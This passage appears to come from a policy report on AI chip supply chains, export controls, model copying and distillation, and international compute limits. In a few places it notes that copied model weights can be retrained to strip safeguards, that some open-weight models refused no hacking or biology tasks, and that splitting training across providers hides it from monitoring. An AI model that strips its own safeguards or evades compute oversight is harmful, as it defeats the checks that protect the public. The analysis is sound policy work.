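A month after the forecast, news came out that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML's shares fell about 8 percent. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

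However, the machines meet a weaker milestone than the one in the forecast. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July and that they were being tested for 28-nanometer production. The source who named the company said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a chip factory needs a machine to align layers accurately and run reliably over thousands of wafers, which a first delivery can't demonstrate.

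The forecasters had also allowed for much of this. They knew that Yuliangsheng, whose team Aishengna has absorbed, was aiming for mass production as early as 2027, and they expected its machine to resemble one that ASML introduced in 2009. If China reached that point in 2026 instead, the same method gives 2032 to 2035 for 7-nanometer production at scale, a year earlier than before. So the news is evidence for the early part of the range, if the machines pass their tests.

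The number of machines is small too. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares Aishengna's five machines a year with ASML's 130. Even if Aishengna meets its 2027 target, it will have made 25 machines in two years, while China recently imported an average of 45 DUV machines a year. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could eventually want more than 100 a year. The best sign of progress would be SMIC choosing to use many of Aishengna's machines to make chips for sale.

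In October a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is only one part of an EUV machine. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims to have made it with 90 percent Chinese components and that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, so 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight an hour if speed rose in proportion to power.

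Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that announcements of Chinese EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalls similar excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine but has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Neither Chinese EUV project has reported a working chip, so they give little reason to change the EUV forecast.

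### Do export controls speed up Chinese production?

The Chinese government was trying to develop its own chipmaking technology long before the export controls, although ASML and others argue that cutting China off only makes it do so sooner. The government backed the founding of the lithography company SMEE in 2002 and renewed the effort in 2008 after SMEE fell well short of its goal. It made EUV lithography a national aim in 2015. A 2017 government plan identified hardware as a weak point in China's pursuit of AI leadership, according to Blablová and Rahman. The United States didn't broadly restrict AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment until October 2022.

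Those early programs lacked customers. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometer machine in 2011 but never sold it in quantity, because Chinese chipmakers could buy much better ones from ASML. Similarly, developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software while they could get Nvidia's chips, which supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute before the export controls.

Export controls pushed Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers. After losing access to TSMC in September 2020, Huawei began to support Chinese equipment makers, and one of the most important, SiCarrier, was founded in 2021. Sales of Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and depositing films rose sharply as chipmakers looked for replacements. Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent. Epoch AI expects Huawei's software to improve as more Chinese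 developers have to use it and report its faults.

The controls have probably sped up substitution, mostly by giving Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought from abroad. But faster substitution can still leave China with less compute for many years. Suppose China would have its own 7-nanometer machines in 2038 without controls and in 2034 with them. It would become independent four years sooner, but until then it would have fewer and worse chips than it could have bought. That may suit a government that wants to delay Chinese AI by a few years, but it would work against the aim of keeping China dependent on foreign suppliers into the late 2030s.

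Lifting the controls now probably wouldn't restore the old dependence either, as Beijing's refusal of most H200 deliveries suggests.

### Cutting off repairs

A ban on selling new machines has little effect on those already in China. American companies are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are. Members of Congress want to close this gap with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act.

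The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on their companies through American rules on foreign-made products. The bill would block sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned factories there. It would also forbid servicing at the facilities of SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and several other companies. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

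The same ban would apply to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. That could slow China's development of its own machines as well as its chip production, because the Shenzhen EUV prototype reportedly uses parts from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers.

Some experts believe that advanced machines in China would stop working within a year without service, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that this underestimates China's ability to cope. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and live in China, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to get. The laser in a DUV machine, for example, wears out, and it comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorized dealers already sell copies of many parts. But if ASML's machines did fail,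 China would have almost nothing to replace them with, and ChinaTalk's analyst thinks advanced chipmaking there might stop for some years.

A ban on service would therefore probably reduce output gradually, by slowing repairs and leaving more machines idle. It would hurt most before Chinese machines are ready, and it would give SMIC a much stronger reason to help develop them.

The MATCH Act isn't yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that by late November supporters planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, though negotiators were still working on the text. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue this year, and the Dutch government maintains that each country should decide its own export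 controls. In early December, with a vote in Congress approaching, the Dutch parliament wrote to ask American lawmakers to reconsider, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

### What could any other country build?

No other country could make a useful AI chip in the foreseeable future without suppliers from China, the United States or America's allies. Despite a large electronics industry, a home market of more than a billion people and two decades of state support, China is only now testing its own 28-nanometer machines. Russia has had a strong motive to become independent since the sanctions of 2022. In 2024 it announced its first domestic lithography machine, for 350-nanometer chips, which leading chipmakers were producing in the mid-1990s. India is building a large factory for 28-nanometer and older chips, but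 with technology from a Taiwanese company.

Money wouldn't shorten the wait much. A Gulf state could pay for the factory, but nearly all the companies that sell the machines, chemicals and design software are in countries that could refuse to license the sales. If they did, the Gulf state would have to create most of those industries itself, starting with fewer engineers than China has.

The realistic alternative is to buy Chinese chips. For now Huawei can't meet demand at home, so Beijing would have to take chips from Chinese developers to supply a foreign laboratory. A tenth of Huawei's output in 2026 would give that laboratory 88,000 H100-equivalents, about the same computing capacity as Huawei's campus at Horinger and 6 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The laboratory would also risk American penalties, because the United States considers that using Huawei's most advanced chips anywhere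 in the world may violate its export rules.

If China's memory and chip factories grow as planned, it may have chips to spare in the 2030s and a commercial reason to export them. A permissive country that the United States had cut off could then buy from China instead, much as oil-exporting governments turned to Occidental and ENI when the large oil companies no longer controlled the market.

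## Does control of chips still matter once models can be copied and need less compute?

Control of chips still matters for training the next frontier model and for serving a model to millions of people. It does much less to keep an existing level of ability in one country. Anyone can download models about as good as the best ones publicly available three to seven months ago, and the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, perhaps much faster. Copying or training such models lets AI relocate more easily than oil or tobacco production did, although the models are usually a little out of date.

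### What a copy gives its holder

A laboratory in a permissive country that obtains the weights of a frontier model can run it without paying the developer, and the developer can't cut it off. The laboratory can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, if it has any. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

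A laboratory with a copied model doesn't get the training data, the code, the record of failed experiments or the people who ran them, but it can still improve its copy to some extent. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, its July model. Moonshot had published K3's weights, so others could have tried the same, though without Moonshot's data and experience. A much stronger model would probably require a new and larger training run, so the laboratory would still need chips.

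Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training one. K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, which take up 3 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so 11 of them could store the model, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for handling users' requests. If such a pair could serve 500 people at once (a figure chosen for illustration), a million simultaneous users would need 32,000 B300s, which together have about as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus.

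Serving customers is getting easier, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Counting chips in H100-equivalents therefore understates how fast the capacity to run copied models is growing.

### Stealing a model, or learning from its answers

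Some models have leaked through people who already had access. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The next year an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. A foreign intelligence service could do more than either of these leakers.

Developers can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data leaves the machines that store its weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 300 days to remove 3 terabytes of weights, and by then the model would no longer be at the frontier. Chip controls only limit how widely the thief can use the model and don't prevent the theft.

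A rival can also learn from a model without having its weights, by sending it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. People in the industry call this distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale through resellers and shared subscriptions. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

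The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

Distillation works up to a point. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Smaller models trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion weights, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. The method needed about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. MiniMax, another of the accused companies, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

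Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by more for a single narrow skill. But the follower must still do much of its own training by trial and error, and it needs access to a stronger model. A developer can deny that access by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

### How far open-weight models trail

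Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined benchmark. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

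The gap between open-weight models and the best released models was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. This measure excludes models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the true gap is larger.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for somewhat earlier models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

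Open models may look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers train for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Buyers who need a model for unfamiliar work should probably expect a gap closer to the second range.

The gap also depends on which developers choose to release their weights. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved toward closed ones, while several Chinese companies moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the best downloadable model would fall much further behind, even if China's own models were just as good as before.

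### How many chips an existing ability takes

A developer that can't copy a model may still be able to train its equal with less compute than the original took. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips are rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieve 40 percent of that in practice:

Operations per chip = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

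Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years, and about 1,100 chips will be enough.

Threefold a year is near the low end of the published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that nearly agree. An older one from Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates about threefold from the price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

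More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. For each level of ability, the paper tracks the least training compute any model has used so far to reach it. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

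| Yearly fall in training compute | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |
| 16-fold | 1,800 | 110 | 7 |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 | Less than 1 |

The last row can't be right as a forecast, because it implies that a single chip could train a very large model in under 100 days. The measurement covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and it understates the compute behind distilled models because it leaves out the compute used to train the models they learned from. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the analysis thinks it overstates progress for several reasons. The commenter also considers threefold too low, because estimates based only on the first phase of training miss later training and distillation. Somewhere between threefold and tenfold seems reasonable for a developer catching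 up, though that is a wide range.

Small developers may also gain less than these averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the possibility that most measured progress comes from a few methods that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Someone with 1,100 chips would then get only part of the benefit. However, Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, which is easy to copy.

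Even at the slow rate, export controls can't withhold an existing ability for long. The 1,100 chips are fewer than smugglers often move in one deal, and about 1,450 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would match their rated speed. The American rule on remote access applies above about 760 H100s. The example run would fit under that limit after a little more than three years at the threefold rate, or 19 months at the tenfold rate.

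### Cheaper to run is not cheaper to train

The best-known figure for falling AI costs measures the cost of using finished models, not training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of getting a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

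The price a user pays to run a model includes the developer's profit margin. Prices fall fastest just after a level of ability first appears, at 75-fold a year, and the rate drops to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training. They train a small model on far more data than would be efficient if training were the only cost, so that it performs like a larger one. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had trained on about 20 times as much data per weight as an influential 2022 study recommended. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 13-fold figure in the chip calculation. The price decline matters for a country that has a good model but too few chips to serve many people with it.

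### Why Chinese laboratories stay close with less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek probably trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, a similar model, although the o1 figure is a rough guess. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

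Some simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's training compute. Training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so let both grow at that rate. Meanwhile, the compute needed for the leader's last model falls by a factor of r each year. The follower matches that model after t years, when its own growth and the falling requirement together make up the tenfold difference:

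(5 × r)ᵗ = 10

The gap t is about ten months if r is 3 and seven months if r is 10. A tenfold shortage of compute therefore puts the follower less than a year behind, which is about the same as the long-run average gap and the gap on secret benchmarks. The calculation assumes that the follower learns efficient methods as soon as they exist and that its compute grows as fast as the leader's, which may not continue under the export controls.

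It doesn't explain a gap of only three months, but distillation might. If distillation cut the effective disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the same formula would give a gap of three to five months. After K3 came out, *Kimi K3*, from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimated the gap at three to five months.

Moonshot instead credits K3's improvement to original changes in the model's design, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The article also points out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. This is some evidence for Moonshot's explanation, but the company could have used answers it collected earlier or found ways around the defenses. Chinese developers had also released few strong models in the two months before K3.1 Pro.

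*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a design change that matched the usual design's performance with 20 percent less training compute. That makes compute go 1.25 times as far, so Moonshot would need about ten such changes to make up a tenfold disadvantage. Their savings would also have to combine fully, and its American competitors would have to be unaware of all of them. But Moonshot publishes its work, so competitors can adopt the same ideas.

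Companies also copy each other's ideas. Several produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, once they knew it was possible. Epoch AI doubts that such copying favors followers enough to close the gap, and considers distillation the most convincing explanation. Chinese companies may also have more compute than outsiders can count. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained on rented chips in Thailand.

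The reason Chinese developers are close to American ones affects whether frontier AI would relocate if American companies stopped making better models. If Chinese developers are close mainly because they learn from American models, they would slow down too, but if it is because of their own research, they could carry on alone. Distillation probably explains enough of their recent progress that a Chinese company would find it harder to lead than to follow, though such a company has the people and methods to do some of both.

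### Dangers that stay at one level

Defenders of chip controls reply, as Sastry and colleagues did, that the frontier keeps advancing. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use 125 times as much in three years. To keep up, a developer that started with the 29,000 chips in the example would then need 3.6 million, while a follower could repeat the original run with 1,100. The leader would also use every efficient method the follower had. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the necessary size, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, by January 2028.

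This is a good reply when the worry is which country or company has the strongest AI. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable work.

The reply doesn't help when the danger comes from a particular ability, because a terrorist or criminal doesn't need the best model. Hacking is the clearest example. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Better models elsewhere don't remove that ability, though defenders can use them to find flaws first.

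In June 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. That was somewhat premature, since CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But open models catch up within months and soon run on ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks. Export controls on data center chips can't restrict a model that runs on a gaming computer.

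The reply also fails if governments succeed in halting frontier progress. Suppose training the last model before a halt took all of Colossus 2. Horinger had 7 percent of that site's compute when Epoch AI compared the two. If the compute needed to train an equal model fell threefold a year, a site with that share could train one after 2.4 years. If it fell tenfold a year, the site could do so after 14 months. A halt would probably slow these efficiency gains too, since developers discover many of them in large experiments and followers would have no newer models to learn from. Still, chip controls may enforce a fixed limit on capability for only a few years, even if they could preserve a lead indefinitely while the frontier kept advancing.

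### Training across distant sites

Developers build enormous data centers partly because chips that train one model must constantly exchange results. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte, two sites joined by a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need more than 13 minutes to exchange corrections after each step. If the step itself took ten seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

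In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. In a test with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example, the sites could work for 83 minutes between exchanges, so the 13-minute delay would be tolerable.

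Others have since used similar methods over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ run.

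Frontier developers spread training over a few very large sites. Google used several data centers to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fiber. This shows that a frontier model doesn't have to be trained on a single campus, but it doesn't show that a thousand small sites could train one.

Memory is one obstacle to training at small sites. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model the size of K3.1 Pro would need 48 terabytes. In the simplest form of DiLoCo, every site would need that much memory, or 600 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Developers can divide a model among sites instead, but the sites then have to communicate far more often. A developer would therefore find it hard to combine many small batches of smuggled chips into one frontier project, but might be able to combine a few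 large ones.

Spreading AI training across several providers makes it easier to hide. Ansari reports that software can recognize training from a data center's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but is less accurate when a developer divides the training among providers. If a developer rented a modest number of chips from each of several companies, none of them would see the whole project. Satellite images of giant campuses wouldn't reveal it either, and a government would have to combine sales and rental records from many companies. But dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and the developer still has to buy or rent them all.

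## Would the states that hold the chokepoints use them to limit AI?

The states that control chipmaking will probably keep using that control to hold back rivals, but none has yet used it to limit frontier AI everywhere, including at home. The United States has the most leverage and also hosts most frontier development, so it can restrain other countries far more easily than they can restrain it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an American policy meant to help American companies pursue artificial general intelligence and to slow China down. Such a policy may keep the frontier from moving to China, but it doesn't make American developers more careful.

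### What lets a state exploit a hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how ordinary commerce gives some states power over others. Companies tend to route their business through a few hubs, because the hub with the most users is usually the most useful one to join. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

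One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions used it. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with European Union law, Iran lost its normal way to receive money for its oil.

To exploit a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it, as well as laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs it. The United States had jurisdiction over much of the internet and could collect intelligence from the traffic that crossed its territory, but it had no agency that could make American internet companies cut off another country. It has both jurisdiction and the power to give orders over chips, because its export licensing reaches foreign factories that use American technology. Farrell and Newman also point out that the international oil market has too many suppliers to have a single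 point of control, which supports the contrast between oil and chips.

Companies may go further than a rule requires. The American rule of November 2026 required licenses for AI chips going to several Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four of those countries (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). Banks also paused loans for related data centers.

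Each time a state uses a chokepoint against others, it gives them a reason to stop depending on it. According to Farrell and Newman, states stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them, and the American decision in 2018 to cut off the Chinese company ZTE from American suppliers seems to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips.

The same thing has happened between American allies. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. No large Korean factory had to stop, but Samsung and SK hynix found other suppliers, and South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than three-quarters within two years. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, it had lost much of that business. A government that wants to keep a chokepoint therefore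 has to use it sparingly.

### Who can veto what

A government that controls one indispensable step of chip production can deny chips to an outsider without the others' agreement.

| Government | What it could withhold | How soon a buyer would feel it | What might make it hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, design software, factory machines, cloud computing | Days for cloud customers, months for chip buyers | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation |
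| Netherlands | EUV and immersion DUV machines, parts and service | Years for new factories, sooner if machines break down | ASML's revenue |
| Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI processors, most advanced packaging | Weeks | Its reliance on American customers and weapons |
| South Korea | More than 80 percent of HBM | Weeks to months | Samsung's and SK hynix's sales, and their factories in China |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings, wafers, coating machines | Months, as stocks run out | Losing customers for good, as after 2019 |
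| China | Refined rare earths, gallium, its own AI chips | Months | Its own dependence on foreign chips and machines |

Germany has an indirect veto too, because ASML can't build an EUV machine without Zeiss and TRUMPF.

These powers are less equal than they appear. If Taiwan and South Korea refused to supply American AI developers, the United States would still host about seven times as much AI compute as China. Even if America's stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need nearly three years to catch up. The refusal would slow American developers badly, but TSMC would lose the North American customers who provide about three-quarters of its revenue, and both governments would be defying the country they rely on for defense. A Dutch refusal would take even longer to work.

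Some states also value their chokepoints for reasons unrelated to AI risk. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that ASML's machines might deter a war over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwanese suppliers to argue, at home and with Beijing, that Taiwan's stability matters. If supplying everyone helps keep Taiwan safe, its government has little reason to risk that protection by quarreling with Washington over how fast AI should advance.

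So the practical question is whether the United States would limit itself. In June 2026 it restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that it can act against its own companies. But it acted over particular models and relaxed the restrictions within weeks.

### Chinese counter-leverage

China's strongest reply to chip controls is its position in rare earths, metals that most chip factories use in small amounts. Magnets made from them move the wafer inside a lithography machine, cerium compounds polish wafers, and yttrium protects the inside of etching machines. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90 percent. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers also come from China.

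Beijing showed in 2025 that restricting rare earth exports could change American chip policy. In April, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and some Western carmakers soon had to stop production lines. The United States cut off sales of chip design software to China in May and restored them in July, after the two governments agreed to resume trade in magnets. That month Washington also let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the magnet deal.

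In October 2025 China went further and announced a rule modeled on the American one for foreign-made goods. A foreign product would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value, and Beijing would review uses in advanced chips case by case. After President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended the rule for a year. The United States suspended its own rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Farrell and Newman had expected targeted states to use network power against the states that used it first.

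This gives China real leverage, but as with other chokepoints, buyers can develop other sources. Many countries have rare earth ores and mainly lack refineries. After China held back shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and cut its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. Chipmakers also use such small quantities that they could store enough for a long interruption. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that reserves, more varied sourcing and backup suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage, though it calls full American self-sufficiency unrealistic.

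In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is also 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to trace the effects of a chip shortage on products that contain chips. It modeled both a shock to Taiwan and a separation of the US and Chinese economies.

That figure covers whole economies, but at the AI frontier American developers would lose most if Taiwan's factories stopped. China's greater exposure also doesn't mean it would give in first, because a government that controls the press and faces no elections may be able to bear larger losses.

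Fear of retaliation still affects decisions in Washington. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that this fear will help keep the United States from committing fully either to strict controls or to a deal with China. The fear didn't stop the administration from issuing the November rule on remote access days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's leverage has so far delayed and softened American controls without ending them.

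### If every holder agreed to a limit

The most demanding proposal for such an agreement is a draft that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until people knew how to make it safe, which might take decades.

The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ run considered earlier. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The two limits fit together. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform:

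16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At that rate they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with one small hidden cluster could therefore break the training limit only very slowly, and a developer with many would have to connect them without anyone noticing.

The training limit would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a 10²⁴ run would match today's 10²⁶ run in a little over four years, or in two years if it fell tenfold annually. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. The research restriction would be much harder to enforce, because a few people with a whiteboard may be able to develop a new algorithm.

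If every state that holds a chokepoint joined the agreement, the chokepoints would work best against countries outside it. A permissive country could not buy new chips and would need decades to build its own chip industry. The members would be a greater danger, because the United States and China would both still have large stocks of chips and the experts to use them, and either could leave the agreement.

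Treaty members would therefore have to be able to check on one another. Chipmakers' sales records would help, which is a peaceful use of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. But according to Ansari, the methods a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are also the least developed. Ansari argues that inspectors need hardware that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on seals at nuclear sites.

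Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, describe a more speculative safeguard in which several parties would each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a very large training run could start only if enough of them approved. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks that need more than one authorized person to open. A shared key would give the Netherlands or Japan a say over American training that they don't have now, but only if the United States agreed to install the lock. Heim and his coauthors also warn that whoever controlled so much computing power could abuse it.

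MIRI's researchers admit that under the agreement, the world would give up some of the benefits of better AI and the United States would surrender its lead. They acknowledge that inspections might reveal secrets and that the system could help authoritarian governments. They don't expect governments to adopt the agreement soon, so they also set out stages that lead up to it.

More modest proposals have attracted more support. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let governments "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They did not ask for a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence for the letter's premise that AI is advancing quickly toward fully automated research.

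The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in a dialogue in September, and the Center for American Progress urged both countries to use the talks to discuss slowing AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not commit either country to train less, but they would need a channel like it to deal with suspected violations of a limit.

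### If China stayed out

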